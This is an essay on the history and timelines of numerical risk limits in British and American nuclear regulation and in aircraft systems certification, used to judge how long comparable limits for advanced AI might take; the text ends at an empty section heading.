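# How long it takes to set numerical risk limits for advanced AI

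## What a numerical risk limit is and when its clock starts

A numerical risk limit is a number, set in advance, for the most risk a regulator or operator will accept from a hazardous activity. One British limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an industrial plant kills any particular person living near it. Engineers estimate the risk of a design, compare the estimate with the limit, and change the design if the estimate is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space flight among the industries whose regulators require or recommend such limits.

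Developers of advanced AI and the governments that deal with them have adopted the vocabulary of acceptable risk, but mostly without numbers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless they added safeguards. They could define these thresholds by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or by the safeguards around it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not then appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, thought that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as the beginning and end of the process, which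 in turn depends on what a risk limit is.

### Expected harm

Risk, as safety regulators use the word, joins two quantities: how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For an activity that can go wrong in several ways, the usual summary is the expected harm, which adds up the scenarios:

expected harm per year = f₁ × c₁ + f₂ × c₂ + … = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of scenario i, in times per year, and cᵢ is its consequence, in deaths or dollars.

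A hypothetical plant can fail in three ways. A leak happens once in 100 years and kills one person. A fire happens once in 10,000 years and kills 50. An explosion happens once in a million years and kills 10,000. On average, these cause 0.01, 0.005 and 0.01 deaths a year, for a total of 0.025, or one death every 40 years. The explosion adds as much to the total as the leak, but nobody will have seen one, and its frequency is the one engineers know least about. If it actually happens once in 100,000 years, the total rises to 0.115 deaths a year, more than four times the original estimate, and an operating record of ordinary length would not show the mistake.

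Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear power stations, described the same calculation for the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE called a harm multiplied by its probability "detriment". It advised that a single total might supplement a full table of outcomes but should preferably not replace it. The invented plant shows why, since a total of 0.025 deaths a year could equally describe a plant that kills one person every 40 years or one that kills 10,000 people once in 400,000 years.

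### Criteria, limits and goals

A risk criterion is a stated level that someone compares with a risk estimate to decide whether an activity may go ahead. Some criteria are verbal, such as the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A numerical criterion adopted by a regulator or standards body is called a quantitative risk-tolerance standard. A limit is a level that the activity must not exceed. A goal is a lower level that operators aim for, but they don't lose their licence merely for missing it.

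*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts a sequence from international standards in which an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before it identifies or analyses any risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, one reason for this order is that a company that chooses its acceptable level of risk after seeing the estimate has a strong incentive to find the estimate acceptable. But they also note that setting the limit first gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate.

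A numerical limit must also specify which risks it covers. United States rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined then replaced them, so the number more than tripled although the total permitted risk hardly changed. A limit also needs a time base. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year, so comparing their limits requires converting them first.

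Regulators usually write separate criteria for individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills a person in a defined position, such as someone who lives half a mile from the plant. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once, which engineers often draw as a curve of frequency against number of deaths. IGEM (2015), the British gas engineers' institution, defines individual risk as one individual's exposure to many events and societal risk as many individuals' exposure to the same event. Individual risk is calculated for a defined position because an average over the whole population can be meaningless. HSE gives the example of the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding, which is meaningless because what matters is the risk to people who hang-glide.

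Suppose that 100,000 people live around the invented plant and share its risk evenly. Each has a yearly chance of about 1 in 4 million of being killed by it, which most regulators would accept. The explosion could still kill 10,000 of them, and only a societal criterion would take that into account. Regulators agree much less on societal criteria than on individual ones. According to Koessler and colleagues, many use 1 in a million a year for individual risk, while the acceptable frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country.

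### The three bands

Many regulators use two figures. The British scheme, which HSE set out for nuclear stations and other industries have since copied, has an upper and a lower figure with a wide band between them.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity cannot go on in ordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
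| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator does not normally press for more, provided precautions stay in place |

HSE set the figures largely by comparing them with risks people already faced. The upper figure was about the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident in Britain, and the lower figure was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. For workers, HSE set the upper figure at 1 in 1,000.

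HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can, while accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is. The operator of a plant in the middle band therefore has to keep spending on safety, even though the estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000, until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The closer the plant is to the upper figure, the more HSE expects the operator to spend.

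The upper figure is less strict than the word "limit" suggests. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, has turned the scheme into nine numerical targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Each target has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the top of the tolerable band, and a Basic Safety Objective, which marks the bottom. These correspond roughly to a limit and a goal. Only the levels that come from radiation-dose regulations have legal force, and ONR treats the rest as policy guidance for its inspectors. A plant above one of these guidance levels can keep operating if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term, but ONR then wants a plan for the longer term. There is little choice with some stores of radioactive material, because nobody can switch them off. The legal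 duty to reduce risk continues below the objective, although ONR stops spending much of its inspectors' time there.

Comparing a risk with the numerical limit also takes judgement. HSE's engineers first calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen from the chances of the separate failures that lead to it. The calculation left out much of what human operators might do wrong, so in 1988 HSE put the true figure between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. That allowance of up to ten times is large because the whole tolerable band spans only a factor of a hundred.

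### Numbers that look like risk limits

AI policy contains plenty of numbers and thresholds, and three kinds of them are easy to mistake for risk limits.

A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and places extra duties on their developers. The number is exact and fairly easy to check, but it measures an input that is only indirectly linked to harm. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model may or may not do more damage. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

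A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from early 2024, had one for models that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but the threshold still leaves out how many attackers would get hold of the model, how many would want to use it, and how well their targets would defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting such thresholds seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Confusingly, OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

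Risk limits and capability thresholds can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first state how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the stated amount. That level becomes the capability threshold. They want the risk figure to inform the threshold but not determine it alone, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. In their example, a risk limit might forbid any release that raises, by more than a given number of percentage points, the likelihood that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

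The third lookalike is a definition of harm in a statute. Suppose a law requires developers to guard against "catastrophic" events, defined as events that kill more than 100 people or cost more than a billion dollars. This definition sets c in the formula but not f. One company may put the yearly chance of such an event at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10 million. Both fall under the law, and the definition does not make the first company's risk too high. In 1988 HSE set both c and f for nuclear power when it judged that one "considerable accident" in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it preferred to limit the risk at each plant, partly because nobody could know what risks future designs would carry.

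### Four dates

A risk number usually goes through four steps, which can be years apart. First, someone publishes it, perhaps an academic or engineer with no power to impose it. Next, a regulator or standards body officially proposes it. Then the body with the authority to do so formally adopts it. Finally, it comes into routine use, meaning that operators and regulators regularly compare risk estimates with it when making decisions about real plants.

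The question of how long the British nuclear figures took to set has several answers, even in the official history. Nuclear inspectors at HSE first published their principles for assessing reactors in 1979. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in February 1988 as a proposal, and in March the energy secretary told Parliament that the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, would consider comments before forming its own view (Hansard 1988). Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, then suggested a stricter figure of 1 in 100,000. The closest thing to an adoption date is 1992, when HSE published an edition that kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear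 stations.

The use of such limits in decisions is harder to date. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety submission for the UK EPR reactor design, is one example of it. The designers compare their calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the three bands beyond the nuclear industry, and in June 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles.

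The answer is two years if counted from Layfield's recommendation to the official proposal, four from the proposal to adoption, or thirteen from the first assessment principles to adoption. The wider scheme of 2001 came thirteen years after the proposal. Barnes's stricter figure was adopted less than four years after his report. If adoption means enactment as a binding legal limit, most of the targets have still not been adopted. Counting from when the first reactor started up would give a longer period than any of these, but it would include years when nobody was trying to set a number.

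Karnofsky's timescale of decades belongs near the far end of this scale. He was writing about some consensus on the full scope of the risks and solid, widely used practices, which is closest to routine use. He could still be right even if a government proposed a numerical limit for AI tomorrow.

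## From first proposal to working rule: nuclear power in the United States

The safety goals for American nuclear reactors probably have the best-documented history of any numerical risk criterion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, adopted the goals in August 1986. The NRC's 2025 official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces the work back to 1954, through several abandoned numerical proposals. The goals took seven years to write after the NRC's advisers asked for them. Nine years later, the NRC built them into its standard guidelines for judging new requirements, but they still do not determine whether a reactor gets a licence.

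### Protection without a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors until Congress created the NRC in 1974. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but left it to decide what that meant. In 1956 the AEC explained its approach in a letter to Congress. Designers had to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reduce the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protect the public with containment and distance if one happened anyway. The AEC gave no figure for the acceptable minimum, and nobody could have calculated whether a reactor met one.

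Engineers instead chose certain hypothetical accidents, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what would go wrong, and calculated an upper bound on the harm to the public. They also put several barriers and safety systems between the fuel and the outside world, an approach called defence in depth. These methods let the AEC license reactors for two decades without knowing how likely a serious accident was, which meant that it was accepting some unmeasured remaining risk on the public's behalf.

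### The first figures and the first method

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a numerical criterion that set the acceptable frequency of an accident according to its size, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. Larger releases had to be rarer, so the criterion was a falling curve on a graph of frequency against release size. If a release ten times as large is allowed exactly one-tenth as often, every point on the curve has the same expected harm, f × c. With a steeper curve, large accidents must be rarer still. Farmer's criterion gave designers a target, but nobody yet had a method for working out where a whole American power reactor lay on the graph.

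The AEC's staff produced an American figure in 1973, in a technical report on what happens when a reactor fails to shut down automatically during a disturbance. They suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. By "serious" they meant an accident that gave someone off the site a dose above the level in the AEC's siting rules, which was 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose.)

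Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert panel on reactor safety, gave Congress the same number, 1 in a million, as an interim criterion, but defined a serious accident as one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. This made the criterion much looser, because accidents that exceeded the siting doses without killing a planeload of people no longer counted.

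The Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, supplied the missing method in October 1975. It used probabilistic risk assessment to trace how an initial fault could lead, through the failure of one safety system after another, to a melted core and a release of radioactivity. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

A simplified calculation shows how the method works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power about once in 25,000 years. But if a maintenance crew sometimes makes the same mistake on both generators, so that they fail together 1 time in 200, the plant loses all power about once in 2,000 years.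 An analyst who overlooked the shared mistake would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

Critics objected most to the study's stated uncertainty. In 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The NRC still had no criterion for judging risk, because the study had not directly addressed what level would be acceptable, as Travers (2001) noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a proposal from the NRC's senior manager to its commissioners.

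### From Three Mile Island to a draft

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Seven weeks later the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. Its members accepted that risk estimates were uncertain and that engineering judgement would often be the only basis for a decision, but they thought numbers would provide a standard for that judgement. A presidential commission and the NRC's special inquiry then urged the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly. The idea of a numerical criterion and the method both predated the accident, but the accident provided the political reason to complete the work.

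Some NRC staff already needed numbers. In July 1980 the agency's risk analysts suggested interim rules for plants whose risk assessments were coming in. If the estimated chance of severe core damage was above 1 in 100 a year, the operator would have to fix the problem within days. It would have months if the estimate was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and years if it was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in 100,000, it would not have to do anything. The analysts urged users to allow for bias and poor quality in the estimates.

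The agreed criterion took longer because most of the open questions were not about engineering. Sege and Malsch, a policy analyst and a lawyer at the NRC, listed them in *Plan for Developing a Safety Goal* (1980): how much uncertainty is acceptable, whether a single accident that kills many people should count for more than many accidents that kill one each, whether old plants should have to be as safe as new ones, and how much cost should matter. They planned to send the commissioners a policy paper by 12 August 1981. A Senate bill would have required a report to Congress sooner, by the end of June.

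The advisory committee delivered the first full set of trial goals on 31 October 1980. It described choosing the criteria as a mainly social and political task and offered its figures as a first step for debate. Each criterion for risk paired a limit with a lower goal, as the British scheme later did. The goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant was much safer than that, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events could make several systems fail together. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt, if one happened, would lead to a large release of radioactive material.

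The committee based its figures for societal risk on coal power. A coal-fired plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor, would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people through pollution. The committee proposed that the same amount of nuclear electricity should cause no more than 10 delayed deaths from cancer, with a goal of fewer than two. It gave early deaths more weight when a single accident caused many of them, by raising the number of early deaths in each accident to the power 1.2. One accident with 100 early deaths would therefore count as about 250 deaths, compared with 100 for a hundred accidents with one death each.

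Industry groups also proposed limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested limiting the most exposed person's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, and asked for a three-year trial. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, comparable to risks that people accept in everyday life. He argued that protecting its own plant would often require a utility to make it safer than the public demanded.

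The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. At the first, in April, participants discussed what a safety goal should look like in general, and at the second, in July, a specific draft. The staff sent the commissioners a discussion paper in November, three months later than Sege and Malsch had planned. The NRC published a proposed policy for comment on 17 February 1982, almost three years after the accident.

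### What 0.1 percent allows

Under the 1982 draft, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks of death that people nearby already face, and the final policy kept this rule. The NRC applied it separately to prompt deaths, which follow soon after a very large dose of radiation, and to deaths from cancer, which may come decades later.

Turning the percentages into yearly risks requires the background death rates. The NRC took an American's chance of dying in an accident as about 5 in 10,000 a year, and of dying from cancer as about 2 in 1,000. This gives

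prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

cancer death: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The risk of prompt death is an average over people who live within a mile of the site boundary, where a release would be most dangerous. If nobody lives there, the analyst assumes that one person lives a mile away. The risk of cancer is an average over a larger area, whose radius the final policy set at 10 miles. Someone whose risks were exactly at both levels would face a combined yearly risk of 2.5 in a million, above the 1 in a million that HSE called broadly acceptable in Britain.

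The commissioners chose 0.1 percent by judgment rather than calculation. They considered it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and they added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. Because they tied the rule to risks that people already faced, they did not have to defend a bare number such as 5 in 10 million.

The cancer rule also limits societal risk less than it seems to. Suppose 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant. About 200 of them die of cancer each year, so the plant may add an average of 0.2 deaths a year. An accident that happened once in 10,000 years and eventually killed 2,000 of them would reach that limit exactly. If a million people lived there, the plant could add ten times as many deaths and still comply. The advisory committee observed in 1985 that the rule was a goal for individual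 risk, because the number of people affected made no difference to it. In practice, the rule on prompt deaths is usually stricter, so a plant that meets it will generally come well below the permitted cancer risk.

### The trial and the final policy

The NRC revised the draft goals after public comment and reissued them on 14 March 1983 for a two-year evaluation. During that period, staff could not use the goals in licensing, opponents of a plant could not litigate them in hearings, and operators did not have to do risk assessments to show they met them.

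In the evaluation, the NRC staff compared the goals with a few general regulatory decisions the agency had already made, to see whether the goals would have changed them. The decisions mostly agreed with what the goals suggested, but the staff found that the agreement depended on how they applied the goals, how they treated uncertainty in the numbers, and how much weight they gave to matters outside the goals. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the particular numbers, because it may reflect the staff's analytical choices as much as the goals themselves.

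Even so, the trial period led to changes, as the three versions of the policy show.

| | Draft, February 1982 | Trial, March 1983 | Final, August 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths | 0.1% of other accident risks, within 1 mile | Same | Same |
| Cancer deaths | 0.1% of other cancer risks, within 50 miles | Same | Same percentage, within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | No number |
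| Spending on extra safety | $1,000 per person-rem avoided, even below the risk figures | Same sum, mainly for plants that miss an objective | No number |
| Large release | No number | No number | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, for further study |

The change to 10 miles came from a steering group of senior staff. Most of the significant exposure would fall within that distance, and averaging over 50 miles would have understated the risk to people near the plant by including the much smaller risk to people farther away.

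A person-rem is one rem of dose to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In 1982 the NRC proposed to keep comparing the cost of new safety measures with the dose they would avoid, even after a plant had met the risk figures. In 1983 it dropped the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its goal for societal risk and decided that a plant that met all the objectives needed no further cost-benefit analysis. Britain's HSE later took the opposite approach for plants in its tolerable band. In 1986 the NRC removed the dollar figure per person-rem from the policy. The advisory committee had feared that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions, and the commissioners left the subject to later guidance.

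The commissioners dropped the core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 for less obvious reasons. In 1983 they had ranked it below the health objectives and warned that new knowledge might change it. In 1986 they replaced it with a general aim of "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not happen at an American plant. The advisory committee had wanted more emphasis on the number, because it concerned preventing accidents and not just limiting the deaths they caused. In 1990 the commissioners called the figure a very useful benchmark, and their staff have used it ever since.

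*The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported the commissioners' approval of the policy on 20 June. The policy was officially published on 4 August, nearly three and a half years after the start of a trial meant to last two.

### Sabotage and lost land

The goals cover accidents and normal operation but exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. In 1983 the NRC said it excluded them because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but it promised to do everything needed to keep such risks very low. In 2001 Travers sent the commissioners a proposed revision that kept the exclusion and gave the same reason.

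The diesel generators illustrate the difficulty. An analyst can use the record of similar machines to estimate how often a generator fails to start. But a saboteur can choose to disable both generators on the night the outside power fails, and may change the plan after learning how the plant is protected. The chance of an attack depends on what people want and know, and past attacks are too few and too different from one another to give a stable rate. The American goals are therefore a poor precedent for numerical limits on the deliberate misuse of AI, which is much of what AI developers' capability thresholds cover.

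The NRC also left damage to land and property out of its goals. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and underground water but could not find a sound rationale for a limit. In 1985 the steering group thought such losses were too hard to quantify beyond their economic value. In 1997 the staff pointed out that no goal covered contaminated land, although the Chernobyl accident had shown how large such damage could be. In 2000 they considered adding such a goal but decided their models were still too weak to support it. The Fukushima accident reopened the question in 2011. In 2013 the commissioners decided to update their guidance on costs and benefits but did not add a goal, so after almost thirty years of further work on risk assessment, the NRC still had no criterion for a type of harm that everyone agreed was serious.

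### Why the goals could not decide licences

A numerical licensing standard has to give the same answer no matter who applies it, and in 1986 the commissioners did not think risk assessments could do that. They listed gaps in knowledge about how a core melts, how radioactive material moves through a plant, and how a containment building behaves under pressure. They told staff to compare the mean of each estimate with the goals, but also to examine its range and physical assumptions. The goals could be one factor in a licensing decision but never the sole basis.

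In June 1990 the commissioners reconsidered the question with better evidence. Assessments of a sample of plants showed that the plants met the health objectives comfortably, but the commissioners still refused to turn the objectives into licensing requirements because the uncertainties in the overall results remained too large.

There was also a legal reason to keep them separate. The Act requires adequate protection, which the NRC generally presumes a plant provides if it complies with the regulations. The commissioners held that adequate protection had to be judged for each plant on its particular site. They reserved the goals for judging whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. According to NRC (1998), they told their staff in 1990 that the goals defined "how safe is safe enough", although the 1986 policy contains no such statement.

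As a result, the NRC uses the goals mainly to decide when to stop requiring more safety improvements. It can require a licensed plant to add equipment beyond what adequate protection demands, but only if the change brings a substantial increase in safety and its cost is justified. Under guidelines from 1995, the NRC uses the core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 to help decide what counts as substantial. A proposal that cuts the frequency of core damage by that much clearly qualifies for a full analysis of costs and benefits, and the NRC looks more closely at proposals with smaller reductions.

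Industry sometimes set stricter targets than the regulator. By 1990 the designers of new reactors had set themselves a target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage, ten times lower than the NRC's benchmark. The commissioners applauded the target but declined to make it a requirement.

### Seven years on a definition

The commissioners included one new number in the final policy, for further study: a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They did not define "large". NRC's *Task V.A*, an entry in the agency's list of safety issues, marks the work on safety policy as resolved in August 1986, but the attempt to define a large release continued until June 1993, taking almost as long as writing the goals had.

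The NRC wanted the figure because the health objectives are awkward to use. To estimate deaths near a plant, an analyst needs to know the weather, the population and how quickly people would leave. To apply a limit on the release itself, an analyst would need data only on the reactor. In 1989 the staff proposed defining a release as large if it could cause an early death off the site. The commissioners objected that this still depended on the site and asked for a definition based on the plant. In 1991 they approved a plan to find the smallest release that could kill at least one person at a representative site.

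When the staff did the analysis, the definition turned out to be far stricter than the goals it was supposed to stand for. A hypothetical site shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and that a release just large enough to meet the definition kills one of them. If such a release happens once in a million years, the average resident's chance of dying from it is

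1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in a billion a year

The health objective allows 5 in 10 million, which is 500 times as much. In 1990 the commissioners had believed that the release figure and the health objectives differed by no more than a factor of ten. The staff reported in May 1993 that any definition would make the release figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. They recommended abandoning the work, the advisory committee agreed, and the commissioners ended it in June.

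The replacement came from an industry body, the Electric Power Research Institute, which in 1995 defined a large *early* release as one that escapes soon after the core is damaged. In 1997 the NRC's staff adapted the idea to mean a major release before people close to the plant have had time to get away, and set the benchmark at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They worked backwards from existing risk assessments to find a frequency that would meet the objective for prompt deaths. The benchmark matches that objective, 5 in 10 million, if such a release gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of dying (1 in 100,000 × 1 in 20). The staff chose the event and the frequency together, whereas in 1986 the commissioners had fixed the frequency first and left the event to be defined later.

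In 2001, Travers proposed writing the benchmarks for core damage and large early releases into the policy, along with a sentence saying that the safety goals were goals and not limits. The commissioners had asked for most of these changes, but they rejected the proposal and told the staff to come back when other work on using risk assessments had progressed. The official policy has not changed since 1986, and the figures staff use most are in their guidance.

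### The rule of 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a licensing framework that would suit any type of reactor. The existing rules assumed that a reactor was cooled by ordinary water, and some of their concepts made little sense for other designs. In a molten-salt reactor, for example, the fuel may already be liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning.

In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method for such reactors that brought back something close to Farmer's curve. Designers plot each possible accident by its frequency and its dose at the site boundary, and compare it with a target line. They also add up the risks from all accidents and check the totals against the health objectives, expressed in the method as yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. The NRC warned that the target line was not a regulatory limit.

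The new framework, Part 53, gave the NRC a chance to turn the objectives into law. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) was published as a final rule on 30 March and took effect on 29 April as an alternative to the older licensing rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that risk assessment, which used to play a mostly supporting role, is now central to the process and helps determine which equipment needs special care and how to plan for emergencies.

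But Part 53 sets no numerical limit on overall risk. Applicants must propose a "comprehensive" measure of risk and a corresponding level of performance, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. In its responses to public comments, NRC (2026) wrote that the health objectives are one acceptable choice and that applicants may propose others. One commenter had asked for a number. Another had warned that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC disagreed with both, saying that applicants needed flexibility and that many other requirements also contributed to safety.

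The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reported that officials had listed a proposal on health objectives among those they changed. That seems to conflict with the NRC's responses, which say the objectives were already optional in the 2024 proposed rule, as they are in the final rule. The most likely explanation is that the officials were thinking of an earlier stage. One commenter recalled that the commissioners had told staff to take the objectives out of previous drafts.

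Part 53 still sets a firm number for design-basis accidents, the ones a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives it as a dose of 25 rem at set boundaries around the reactor. The AEC's staff used the same dose in 1973 to define a serious accident, but attached a frequency of 1 in a million to it. Part 53 attaches no yearly frequency to the dose limit, so the limit restricts the consequences of certain accidents without setting an acceptable level of overall risk.

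Even the performance levels that applicants propose will not bind a plant from day to day. K&L Gates quotes the NRC as saying they are not "a real-time requirement". The 1986 objectives do not limit day-to-day risk either, because they are yearly averages. The NRC's staff pointed out in 1998 that risk can rise sharply but briefly during maintenance, when a shut-down reactor has less cooling water than usual, while the average for the year hardly changes.

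In March the NRC said it intended to issue guidance with more information on acceptable methods. Applicants who want figures the NRC has already accepted can still use the 1986 health objectives.

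## Numbers taken from accident records: aircraft systems

The NRC had very few reactor accidents to learn from when it chose its safety goals, but British aviation regulators in the 1960s had decades of crashes. They used them to derive a limit that aircraft designers still work to, which is that any failure of an aircraft's systems that would kill several people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. "Systems" here includes the flight controls, hydraulics and electrics, but not the structure of the wings or fuselage. The derivation is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

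### From a crash rate to one in a billion

The regulators were writing a safety standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight-hour, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

all system failures together: 1 in 1 million × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per flight-hour

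This total was hard to use. An engineer could not tell whether the hydraulics were good enough until colleagues had analysed every other system and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic "failure conditions", such as the loss of all power to the flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

each failure condition: 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour

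The three inputs vary in quality. The accident rate came from experience, the tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption that later European guidance called arbitrary. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which was the rate for all causes together when the regulators started.

Regulators knew from the accident record how often airliners crashed, but they still had to decide what rate to accept. They decided that new designs should crash no more often than old ones. The FAA later adopted the numbers for a similar reason. Designers kept adding systems that an aircraft could not fly safely without, and the agency did not want the chance of a catastrophe to rise as a result.

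In a 1982 book, E. Lloyd and W. Tye worked out what the limit would mean for a fleet. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, fly 300,000 hours a year in total. At a combined rate of 1 in 10 million per hour for all hundred conditions, a catastrophe would happen about every 33 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He was replying to another specialist, who half-remembered the assumed number of conditions as 10 and was not sure that anyone had written it down.

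Fleets have since grown, and Ladkin reports 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. If they also flew 3,000 hours a year and all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, a catastrophe would happen about once every three years. Any single condition would still be unlikely to occur in the fleet's lifetime.

### How designers use the number

The limit of one in a billion is the strictest of four. Like Farmer's curve for reactors, these limits require worse outcomes to be rarer, and the permitted probability is a hundred times smaller at each step up in severity.

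| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their jobs properly, or a few people are seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

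Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor failures. For catastrophic ones, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to distinguish 1 in a billion from 3 in a billion.

The calculation normally averages the risk over the length of a typical flight. This could understate the risk of a failure that matters only during landing, because a flight has one landing however long it lasts. If such a failure had a probability of 5 in a billion per flight, averaging it over ten hours would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would look acceptable. The FAA requires the manufacturer to divide by one hour instead, so the result stays at 5 in a billion.

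Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. British regulators had the same rule for Concorde, so they set no figure for individual catastrophic failures in the original Concorde standard. They introduced the figure of one in a billion when they extended the approach to their requirements for other aircraft, and it applied only to combinations of failures.

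### Decades of use before a common rule

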